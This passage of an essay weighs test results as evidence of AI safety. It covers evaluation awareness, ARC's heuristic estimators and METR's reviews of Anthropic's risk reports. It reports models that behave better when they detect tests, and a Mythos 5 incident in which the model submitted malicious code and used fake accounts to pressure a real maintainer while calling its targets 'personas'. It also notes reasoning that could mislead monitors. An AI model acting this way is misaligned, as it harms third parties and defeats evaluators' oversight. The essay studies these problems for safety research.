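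In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add a certain kind of label to their computer code more often in tests than in real use. After the researchers removed every detectable mention of testing from one model's reasoning, it still added the labels 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller model did so 65 points more often. A monitor that searched the reasoning for the word "test" would have missed this difference.

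### Whether recognition changes conduct

A model that recognises tests might behave the same anyway. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, investigated this by finding the internal signal for test awareness and turning it up or down. With the signal turned down, the model Qwen3 carried out 41.8 per cent of harmful tasks that the researchers presented as real, up from 20.1 per cent normally. Ordinary safety tests would therefore make Qwen3 look about twice as safe as it is when it doesn't suspect a test. Another model, QwQ, normally carried out 36.2 per cent of the tasks. This fell to 28.8 per cent with the signal turned down and rose to 56.3 per cent with it turned up, perhaps because QwQ treated the tasks as an exercise in which nobody could get hurt.

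*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

Simply telling a model that it is being tested has a less clear effect. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0 per cent of them on average. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response reduced the rate to 13.2 per cent, but telling them instead that the situation was real reduced it to 12.2 per cent. Perhaps either statement makes a model more cautious.

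So recognition can make test results too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on the model. The 90 per cent calculation assumes they are too optimistic. A reviewer needs to know which is true of a particular model, and can't tell from the number of passes.

### Replaying a real attack

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on hacking puzzles, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The institute's security team discovered the problem from unusual data transfers, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

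Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as though they were part of the test. If it really believed that, the attack might be weak evidence of how it behaves when it knows that people are real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by replaying the incident offline. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with simulated responses to its actions, or asked it about the maintainer and what the test allowed.

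After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Of the other six models in this experiment, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also often attacked where they had said that an attack would cause real harm.

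Mythos 5 would therefore have passed a safety test that only asked it whether the attack was acceptable. The replays also make an honest mistake less likely. The model often had bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers keep such files too. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They concluded that testers should take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says that it is in a simulation. They also warned that such reasoning could mislead a monitor that reads it, making failures harder to notice.

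The institute then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges in which attacking an outsider was against the rules.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
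| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a clean record, and the 3/n rule would give them the same bound for the same number of runs. But as with bismuth and wax, identical records support different predictions. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked too difficult, so it might attack if someone gave it better tools. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was wrong or against the rules, which is more reassuring.

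Even the record of Opus 5.5 is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2 per cent of runs that its conduct might be under test, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether those models behaved better or were just better at recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the responses it got were fake, so its 32 per cent may not be a good guide to its behaviour in a real challenge either.

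### What the statistician can reply

A statistician might say that this is already well known. Textbooks explain that the 3/n rule assumes independent tests from the same source as the cases of interest. The bound follows whenever those assumptions are true, whether the tests are of chatbots or brake pads, and anyone who uses the rule when they are false has misapplied it.

That is correct, and it makes the rule universal in the sense that Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend, as a guarantee relative to an assumption the user supplies. But it also means that 3,000 passes support a conclusion about use only if certain facts hold, and we can't tell from the passes whether they do. Norton would call those facts the warrant, and a deductivist would call them missing premises. People also needed knowledge of AI models to see that "from the same source" could fail because the system under test recognises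 the tests.

A Bayesian can put the doubt into numbers. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is bad, meaning that it ordinarily fails 1 per cent of the time, and that otherwise it practically never fails. The reviewer also thinks there is a 10 per cent chance, independently, that the model recognises every test and behaves well in it. A bad model that didn't recognise tests would almost certainly have failed at least one of 3,000. After a clean record, the probability that the model is bad is therefore about

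(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024

Three million more passes would leave it at 0.024. Only a different kind of evidence that bears on the 10 per cent can reduce it.

Someone who accepts arguments by default will take a clean record as support for the claim of safety until a critic produces a defeater. Test recognition is an undercutting defeater. Researchers have measured it in many models, so it is more than a bare possibility, and it seems fair to expect developers to answer it. A meta-inductivist would want to know how well clean records have predicted conduct after release, but reviewers of AI safety cases have no long history of such predictions to consult.

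The rule is still useful, because an expert on a model who knew no statistics might well think 3,000 passes plenty for ten million uses. The rule corrects that mistake. It also shows how much the result changes when an assumption fails, such as by a factor of ten when the model recognises 90 per cent of tests.

Developers can try to make the assumption true. In 2025 Marcus Williams and colleagues proposed building tests from real conversations by deleting the last response and having another model write a new one. Li and colleagues found that even with up to nine messages replaced, the identity of the model that wrote the original still affected how much the conversation looked like a test. Developers can also check a random sample of real use after release, when there is no test to recognise, but any failures they find will already have affected someone.

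### Systems that keep changing

Some people object to the whole inference, arguing that induction works on things that change slowly, such as swans and planets. AI developers keep changing their models, so the version being tested may no longer exist by the time testers finish.

A stable underlying process is a better condition than slow change. Forecasters can predict weather that changes by the hour because the physics behind it stays the same. A released model need not change at all. If its developer keeps the same trained model, tools and instructions, it is much more constant than a population of swans, although its users may change what they ask of it. The 3/n bound can apply to that version for as long as the developer keeps it.

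The objection is much stronger against applying one version's results to the next. In the institute's simulated challenges, the rate of attempted attacks fell from 60 per cent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1, but rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. In this respect a model family is more like wax than bismuth, because a result for one member doesn't reliably hold for the others. Anyone who had treated GPT-5.5's clean record as true of OpenAI's models in general would have been badly wrong.

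Some patterns seem to carry over. For example, each company's newer models tend to recognise tests better than its older ones. If that continues, passing the same 3,000 tests will be weaker evidence of safety with each release.

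## Formal rules for heuristic arguments about neural networks

Tests reveal little about failures that are too rare to show up in them, or that a model avoids when it detects a test. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group in California, is trying to estimate how often a neural network fails by analysing its weights, the numbers set by training, instead of sampling its behaviour. This reasoning would rarely amount to a proof, so the Center is looking for general rules for mathematical arguments that fall short of proof. If it finds them, they will closely resemble the universal rules of non-deductive inference that Norton thinks cannot exist.

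### Counting twin primes without proof

If someone can estimate the probability of each of two events but knows nothing about how they are related, the natural guess for the probability of both is the product of the two. This is correct if the events are independent. The same guess for averages is E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]. Christiano, Neyman and Xu call this the presumption of independence (*Formalizing the presumption of independence*, 2022). Like Baker's schema, it is a default that anyone can overturn by showing how the events or quantities are related.

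The main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A number near x has a chance of about 1/ln x of being prime, and so does the number two above it. If the two are independent, the chance that both are prime is about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x below one million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs.

But x and x + 2 are related. If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a number picked at random. If x is a prime above 3, it leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, then x + 2 is a multiple of 3. So the chance that x + 2 is not a multiple of 3 is only one half, compared with two thirds for a number picked at random, and this lowers the estimate by a quarter. The same reasoning for any odd prime p multiplies the estimate by p(p − 2)/(p − 1)².

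| Divisibility taken into account | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,250 |
| By 2 | 12,500 |
| By 2 and 3 | 9,370 |
| By 2, 3 and 5 | 8,780 |
| By 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 8,540 |
| By every prime | 8,250 |

The true count is 8,169, so the last estimate is only 1 per cent too high. But no step proves anything about the number of pairs, because each still depends on the assumption that x and x + 2 have no further relation.

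The argument about divisibility by 2 is sound, but it made the estimate worse, moving it from about 1,900 too low to about 4,300 too high. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen even with an ideal method, and they warn that someone who picks arguments to mislead can usually succeed. Hearing two opposing debaters doesn't always help, because the arguments on one side may be quicker to make. A reviewer can accept a valid proof from anyone, but with heuristic arguments it matters who chose them and what they left out.

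The presumption can also fail completely. It predicts 6,250 pairs of consecutive numbers below one million that are both prime, and infinitely many such pairs in all, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, since one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The presumption also implies that a³ + b³ = c³ almost certainly has a solution in positive whole numbers. A search up to a million finds none, an outcome with a probability of about 5 per cent if the presumption was right. Algebra then shows that any large solution would have to come from a smaller one. This lowers the estimated probability of a solution from 1 to 0, and the original estimate did not account for the possibility of such a discovery.

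### What a heuristic estimator would have to do

Christiano and colleagues want to do for such arguments what proof checkers do for proofs. A proof checker is a program that can check a proof in any branch of mathematics by its form. A heuristic estimator would be an efficient program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess at its value. Other people or programs would have to find the arguments. The estimator should have six properties:

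- Its estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates of the parts.
- If someone proves that a quantity isn't negative, there is an argument that stops the estimator from giving it a negative value.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- It treats two quantities as independent until an argument relates them.

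In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. Their own attempt, cumulant propagation, can violate the condition about proofs. Suppose that X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. X and Y have a correlation of 0.9, and so do Y and Z, but nobody has worked out the correlation between X and Z. Cumulant propagation treats the missing figure as zero. Its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

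1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2

although a square cannot be negative. A better guess for the missing correlation is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. For relations among many quantities at once, though, they knew of no repair that avoids an exponential increase in computing time.

Some desirable properties conflict. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman 2024) studies estimators for the probability that a logical circuit outputs 1. An efficient estimator can add correctly and respect proofs as closely as one likes, but its estimates are partly arbitrary. No efficient estimator can also keep every estimate between 0 and 1, unless a large class of counting problems that computer scientists think are hard turns out to be easy. The proof of this result gives the estimator some easy facts about a family of formulas, including their average. With estimates confined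 to that range, the estimator can match the average only by getting every formula exactly right, which amounts to counting its solutions.

Irrelevance is hard even to define. One natural estimator gives each of three unknown circuits a probability of 0.5, but raises these probabilities to 0.56 when it also receives facts about a fourth circuit that would be true whatever the first three were.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, proposed that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, an estimator might be asked for the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. With no other information, it would estimate each digit as 4.5 and the sum as 90. Calculating that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and calculating all twenty digits gives the correct sum,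 78. Before seeing any calculation, the estimator should predict that its later estimates will average 90, since otherwise its current estimate should already be different.

An estimator could satisfy this trivially by recognising questions about its own future estimates and repeating its current answer. The 2024 paper therefore tried requiring errors to average out over many similar problems. For one family of problems, the most straightforward way to combine two arguments and meet this standard was computationally intractable. For another, a method that met the standard sometimes gave negative estimates for quantities that had to be positive. The paper concludes that this approach is unlikely to succeed, which leaves no agreed way to combine arguments that point to different answers.

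### From weights to rare failures

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains how an estimator might help with safety. Suppose a catastrophe detector flags a network's output only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, all three hold for one input in 10¹⁸. Estimating that rate by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas about three million are enough to estimate the three separate rates.

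If the conditions always occur together, the true rate is one in a million, a trillion times higher. The estimate is therefore a best guess, not an upper bound like the one the 3/n rule gives.

An estimator can work from the weights alone by summarising the range of possible inputs in a few statistics and calculating how each layer of the network changes them. For example, if the number reaching an artificial neuron follows a bell curve, a formula gives the chance that it is more than six standard deviations above average, about one in a billion, without any sampling. But actual distributions often differ from a bell curve most at the extremes, where rare failures occur. Statistics called cumulants can correct for this. The first two orders are averages and covariances, and the higher orders measure departures from a bell curve.

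The Center wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", meaning roughly that they follow from the network's structure, though it has no formal definition of the term. Suppose an estimator is run on a hundred of a network's 2ⁿ possible inputs and the network outputs 1 every time, while the only available argument suggests an average output of 0. Anyone relying on samples would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because no argument connects the hundred observed outputs with the rest. Christiano, Neyman and Xu deliberately exclude enumerative induction because they want to know why a network behaves as it does. They accept that realistic reasoning needs induction as well as heuristic arguments, and that a large enough run of contrary cases should override a heuristic argument.

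If a network can be assessed without running it, it has no chance to detect that it is being tested. But someone still has to describe mathematically which inputs the network will receive, which is much easier for a board game than for questions from the public. A network more capable than the catastrophe detector might also produce harmful outputs that the detector misses.

### Results on random networks

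In 2025 the Alignment Research Center worked on a simpler problem about random planes through the centre of a sphere. Each plane divides the sphere in half, and the task is to estimate what fraction of the sphere lies on the chosen side of every plane. With two planes, the presumption of independence gives a quarter. If the two chosen sides face directions 60 degrees apart, the true answer is a third, so the estimator has to correct for the angles. The Center reports a method that does this for many planes at least as accurately as sampling with similar computing time. It extended the method to some random logical formulas and random matrices.

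*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) gave a larger result, for simple layered networks with random weights. Its improved version of cumulant propagation uses a network's weights to estimate that network's average output over random inputs without running it. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage in estimating the probability of extreme outputs grew as those outputs became rarer.

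They also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the method needs less computing time than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof ignores constant factors, so it guarantees an advantage only for sufficiently wide networks. It also covers only neurons that compute polynomials, while the main experiments used a more common type that replaces negative numbers with zero.

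Plain sampling is a fairly weak baseline for rare events, because one can also search for inputs that cause the event and then correct for the bias this introduces. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the Center's earlier work, reports that methods using a network's internals beat plain sampling in that work too. Comparing the new method with the best search of this kind would be a harder test.

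These networks had about 330,000 weights and were untrained. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. The Center has made progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final layer is trained, but it had not solved even that case as of its 2025 account.

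The Center hopes to produce an explanation of each network while training it, using about as much computation as the training. One idea in the post is to replace the original random process with a more structured one that could plausibly have produced the trained weights. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises a difficulty with language models, which learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Mathematics alone cannot explain why, so the explanation would have to take this as given, along with a great many other facts about the world.

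### Whether one estimator would refute Norton

Christiano and colleagues apply the presumption of independence to an unusually wide range of subjects, including prime numbers, cryptographic functions and billiard balls. They estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for over three quarters of the unsolved problems in number theory on Wikipedia's list, though they had no formal way to exclude bad arguments that convinced them. An estimator that worked for all these subjects and for trained networks would be a strong counterexample to Norton's claim that all inductive inference is local. Its arguments would contain domain knowledge, but deductive logic isn't local just because the premises of a deduction contain domain knowledge too.

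A material theorist can answer that independence is a factual claim about each case. The claim is nearly true of the primality of x and x + 2, once one allows for divisibility, and false of x and x + 1. Billiard balls that start at random on the left half of a frictionless table soon spread over both halves, as the presumption of independence predicts, but balls that all start out moving parallel to the dividing line can stay where they are. Norton's argument from hostile worlds has to be adjusted for mathematics, because the primes are the same in every possible world. It can use problems where the presumption fails instead, such as whether x and x + 1 are both prime.

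The theorem about random networks fits this answer well. Wu and colleagues assume that the weights were drawn independently at random, which is a fact about how the network was made, like the pollster's random choice of voters. Training destroys that independence. If the Center then has to find a new random process for each trained network, it will be looking each time for a fact that warrants the inference.

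A defender of rules can reply that the presumption of independence is only a default guess, not a claim that the quantities are independent. The estimator would determine how far to revise the guess when someone finds a relation between them. Norton would ask why the guess should be any good, as he did about Baker's schema. The best answer may be that quantities with no discoverable relation usually do behave almost independently. If that is true in every subject, a fact supports the rule, as Norton requires, but that fact isn't specific to one subject.

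Existing methods don't yet show this. The Center used polynomial approximations for the planes and cumulants for the random networks. It doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work when the final layer has been trained. Its stated goal also allows a different estimator for each network design, although it has formulated a version with a single estimator for all computer programs.

A good test would fix one estimator in advance and give it sound and spurious arguments about primes, circuits and several kinds of trained network that its designers had not studied. If the unadjusted estimator told sound arguments from spurious ones and was as accurate as sampling, Norton's claim about locality would be very hard to defend. If each new kind of network needed its own estimator, based on a separate fact about what training does to the weights, Norton's account would fit the results better. Another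 impossibility theorem like Neyman's would not settle the question, because it would limit what a program can work out in a reasonable time, while Norton's claim is about what makes an inference good, however long it takes.

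## What decided published reviews of AI safety arguments

No program can yet work out from a trained network's weights how often it will fail, so people still have to judge developers' arguments that their models are safe. Some of the fullest published reviews of such arguments come from METR, a small non-profit in California that evaluates AI models. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's arguments that its own models posed little risk of catastrophe. METR accepted the main conclusion each time but often rejected part of the reasoning.

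### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models that existed on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic had not released. It argues from eight claims that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment is low:

1. The models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.
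2. The misalignment Anthropic knows about has a low expected harm.
3. The models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive.
4. Unknown misalignment that appears only in some situations has a low expected harm.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in some situations.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unknown, pervasive misalignment.
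7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen.
8. There is little risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned.

According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had rated this risk "very low" in its previous report.

Anthropic has less confidence in its safeguards against unknown, pervasive misalignment than in its other safeguards, so its argument relies heavily on the claim that the models are very unlikely to have it. It gives four reasons for this claim: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training that researchers had designed to go wrong, the particular training these models received, and its tests of the models. By Anthropic's own account, each reason alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and it reaches "very unlikely" by combining them.

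That works only if the reasons can fail separately. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of being misaligned, and each of two checks catches 80 per cent of misaligned models and never raises a false alarm. If the checks are independent, a model that passes both has a 1 per cent chance of being misaligned. If the checks miss the same models, the chance is nearly 5 per cent.

Anyone who reads the headings of Anthropic's argument can ask whether its reasons overlap. For instance, experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the tests of those models would have revealed misalignment, and the tests of the new models may miss the same problems. To find out whether they do, a reviewer needs to know how Anthropic tests its models.

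### Agreeing for a different reason

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low. But METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The review called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

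The difference matters for the next model because developers are constantly trying to remove the limits on what their models can do. Anyone who accepts METR's reason therefore has to ask the question again with every release.

Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If Anthropic would have found a low risk whether or not the risk was low, its finding would not be evidence that the risk is low. This point applies to evidence in general, and a statistician could make it about a medical test. But judging how likely these methods were to miss a higher risk takes knowledge of AI models.

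Another of METR's findings depended on unpublished information. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples the company had withheld from the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An expert reading the public version might have suspected this but would not have had the evidence. Knowledge of the subject and access to the facts of a case often go together, but a reviewer can have either without the other.

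Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, had only the public version when writing *Anthropic Risk Report*, but knew the subject. Mowshowitz noticed the disclosure that training had put grading pressure on the reasoning that models write before they answer. A newcomer might overlook this, but a specialist would worry that a model trained this way could learn to write reasoning that scores well, which would make the reasoning less useful for detecting bad intentions.

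### A bad argument for a true conclusion

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument, made in a February report, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used Opus 4.6. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", that the sample was too small and that the possible answers were too coarse.

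These objections require no knowledge of AI. For example, if twenty randomly chosen employees all answer "no", the usual 95 per cent bound still allows up to 14 per cent of the whole staff to disagree.

METR's other objections required more knowledge of the subject. It knew from its own research that people give unreliable answers to surveys of this kind. In an experiment METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but the tools had made them 19 per cent slower. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it could do all of it, which Anthropic had overlooked in its argument.

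On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields. So METR found several faults in the argument using general rules, but it needed facts about the model to judge whether the conclusion was true.

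### Earlier and later reviews

METR's first review in the series covered a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. They released the report with METR's review and an internal one.

Anthropic (2025) removed passages from its report that might help people misuse its models or would reveal commercial secrets, but it showed them to METR and asked whether removing them was appropriate. It also supplied other unpublished evidence for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and both organisations revised their documents during the review. Anthropic's final report may therefore already address some of METR's objections, so it is hard to tell from the published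 documents what difference the review made.

METR also had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith. It warned that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review. Expertise only partly solves this problem, because a specialist given false records can reason well from them and still reach a false conclusion.

When METR reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found the evidence generally clear but the reasoning weak in places. The main disagreement was about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, which had also been an issue in October.

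In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. By then METR had seen a private version of the report and a large amount of internal data.

The table sorts the main findings of the 2026 reviews by what they rested on.

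| Review | Finding | What it rested on |
|---|---|---|
| March | The alignment tests may not be sensitive enough | A general question that takes knowledge of AI models to answer |
| May | Anthropic counted a missing answer as "no" | A false premise that anyone with the survey answers could spot |
| May | The survey was too small and too coarse | General rules of statistics |
| May | The argument ignored partial automation | A gap in the argument, which knowledge of AI research makes easier to see |
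| May | Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research and development | Tests of the model and later events |
| October | Limited capability was the main reason for low risk | Knowledge of what the models could do |
| October | Monitoring was weaker than it looked | Unpublished examples |
| November | The models may have crossed the early warning threshold | A judgement by specialists who had seen internal data |

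The faults found by applying general rules were the easiest to prove, but they had less effect on METR's view of the actual risk. However, these reviews come from only one organisation and cover only one developer. METR is known for testing AI models, so it may be inclined to look for answers in tests.

### The case for checklists

METR already uses something like a general checklist. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* assesses how rigorous the analysis is, whether the information is adequate and how far METR agrees with the claim, and it grades how serious each problem is. If every reviewer used the same checklist, readers could compare reviews of different developers and see whether a developer had fixed last year's problems.

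A checklist also lets more people take part. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. When a reviewer shows that Anthropic miscounted an answer, other people can check the finding and learn to look for similar mistakes, which they can't do with a specialist's overall impression.

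Just having to hand over records can expose a mistake. While assembling material for METR, Anthropic found the hacking transcripts that its first search had missed. A rule that someone else must be shown the complete records would work in any industry.

But Cotra also notes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. A checklist that only required developers to run the benchmarks would give them credit for results that nobody knows how to interpret.

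### The case for access, and its price

Specialists with access to a company can learn things that other outsiders can't. From August to October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR (2026) had said in a June progress report that deeper access let it put limits on risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

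Even with this much access, METR's estimate was uncertain. Using Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR settled on about 2, but said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

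Readers can't fully check this judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was able to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

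Some people don't think METR is independent enough for that. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It has only about 35 employees. It doesn't accept payment from AI developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars.

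Gyges's objection about power is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. But unlike a bank, which can't send its supervisor away, Anthropic can end METR's access. Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review, although it made no redactions and METR says none of its conclusions were changed.

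A reviewer too close to Anthropic would probably have accepted all five main conclusions, but so would an honest reviewer if the models were safe. METR's agreement is weak evidence either way about its independence. Its criticisms are better evidence, since a reviewer that mainly wanted to please Anthropic is unlikely to have called its report "far from adequate". Still, METR may have held back other criticisms, and outsiders can't tell whether it did.

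A reviewer's independence matters much less when anyone can check the finding. A miscounted survey answer is a mistake no matter who points it out. The same applies to reviews by AI models. Anthropic's August report included Claude's review of the misalignment argument. Claude's approval would be poor evidence that Claude is safe, because a misaligned model would also have a reason to approve. But people could confirm any real gap it found in the argument.

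### Testing the reviewers

A published review lists the flaws the reviewers found but can't show how many they missed. To measure that, researchers would have to plant known flaws in safety arguments and count how many the reviewers find.

They would also have to count false alarms. Suppose that 20 of an argument's 100 steps are flawed. A reviewer who objects to 16 of them, and also to 24 of the 80 sound steps, catches 80 per cent of the flaws, but 24 of the 40 objections are wrong. This matters particularly for AI reviewers, which can produce objections faster than people can check them. For instance, the panel of GPT-4o-mini copies that assessed the hacking argument rated nearly all the defeaters about equally likely, so an engineer would have little idea which to investigate first.

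A controlled comparison could use arguments about retired models, since developers would have fewer reasons to keep their records of those models secret. Each argument would have a sound version and a version with three planted flaws: a step that doesn't follow, a premise that specialists know to be false, and a premise that only the developer's unpublished records contradict.

The researchers would recruit 160 reviewers, half of them AI specialists and half experienced reviewers from other fields. They would randomly give half of each group a checklist and, separately, give half of each group the unpublished records. Each reviewer would assess four flawed arguments and four sound ones, without knowing which were which. For each kind of flaw, the researchers could compare 320 chances to find it with a checklist and 320 without. If all the judgements were independent, the study could detect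 a difference of about 11 percentage points. But a careful reviewer tends to be careful every time, so the study would need more people. AI models could review the same arguments.

The experiment could also measure how depending on the developer affects reviewers. The developer would decide which reviewers to hire for the next round from a randomly chosen half, and a regulator would decide for the rest. If the reviewers who depended on the developer reported fewer real flaws, the difference would be due to dependence rather than ignorance, since the two groups would be equally knowledgeable on average.

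If the checklist helped outsiders find the faulty steps but not the false premises, reviewers would need both the checklist and specialists. The most useful result might be how well outsiders do with the unpublished records. If they find the contradictions about as often as the specialists do, secrecy is a bigger obstacle than lack of expertise, and a law requiring developers to disclose more could remove much of that secrecy. If they notice none of them, disclosure will help only if there are enough specialists independent of the developer to read what it discloses.
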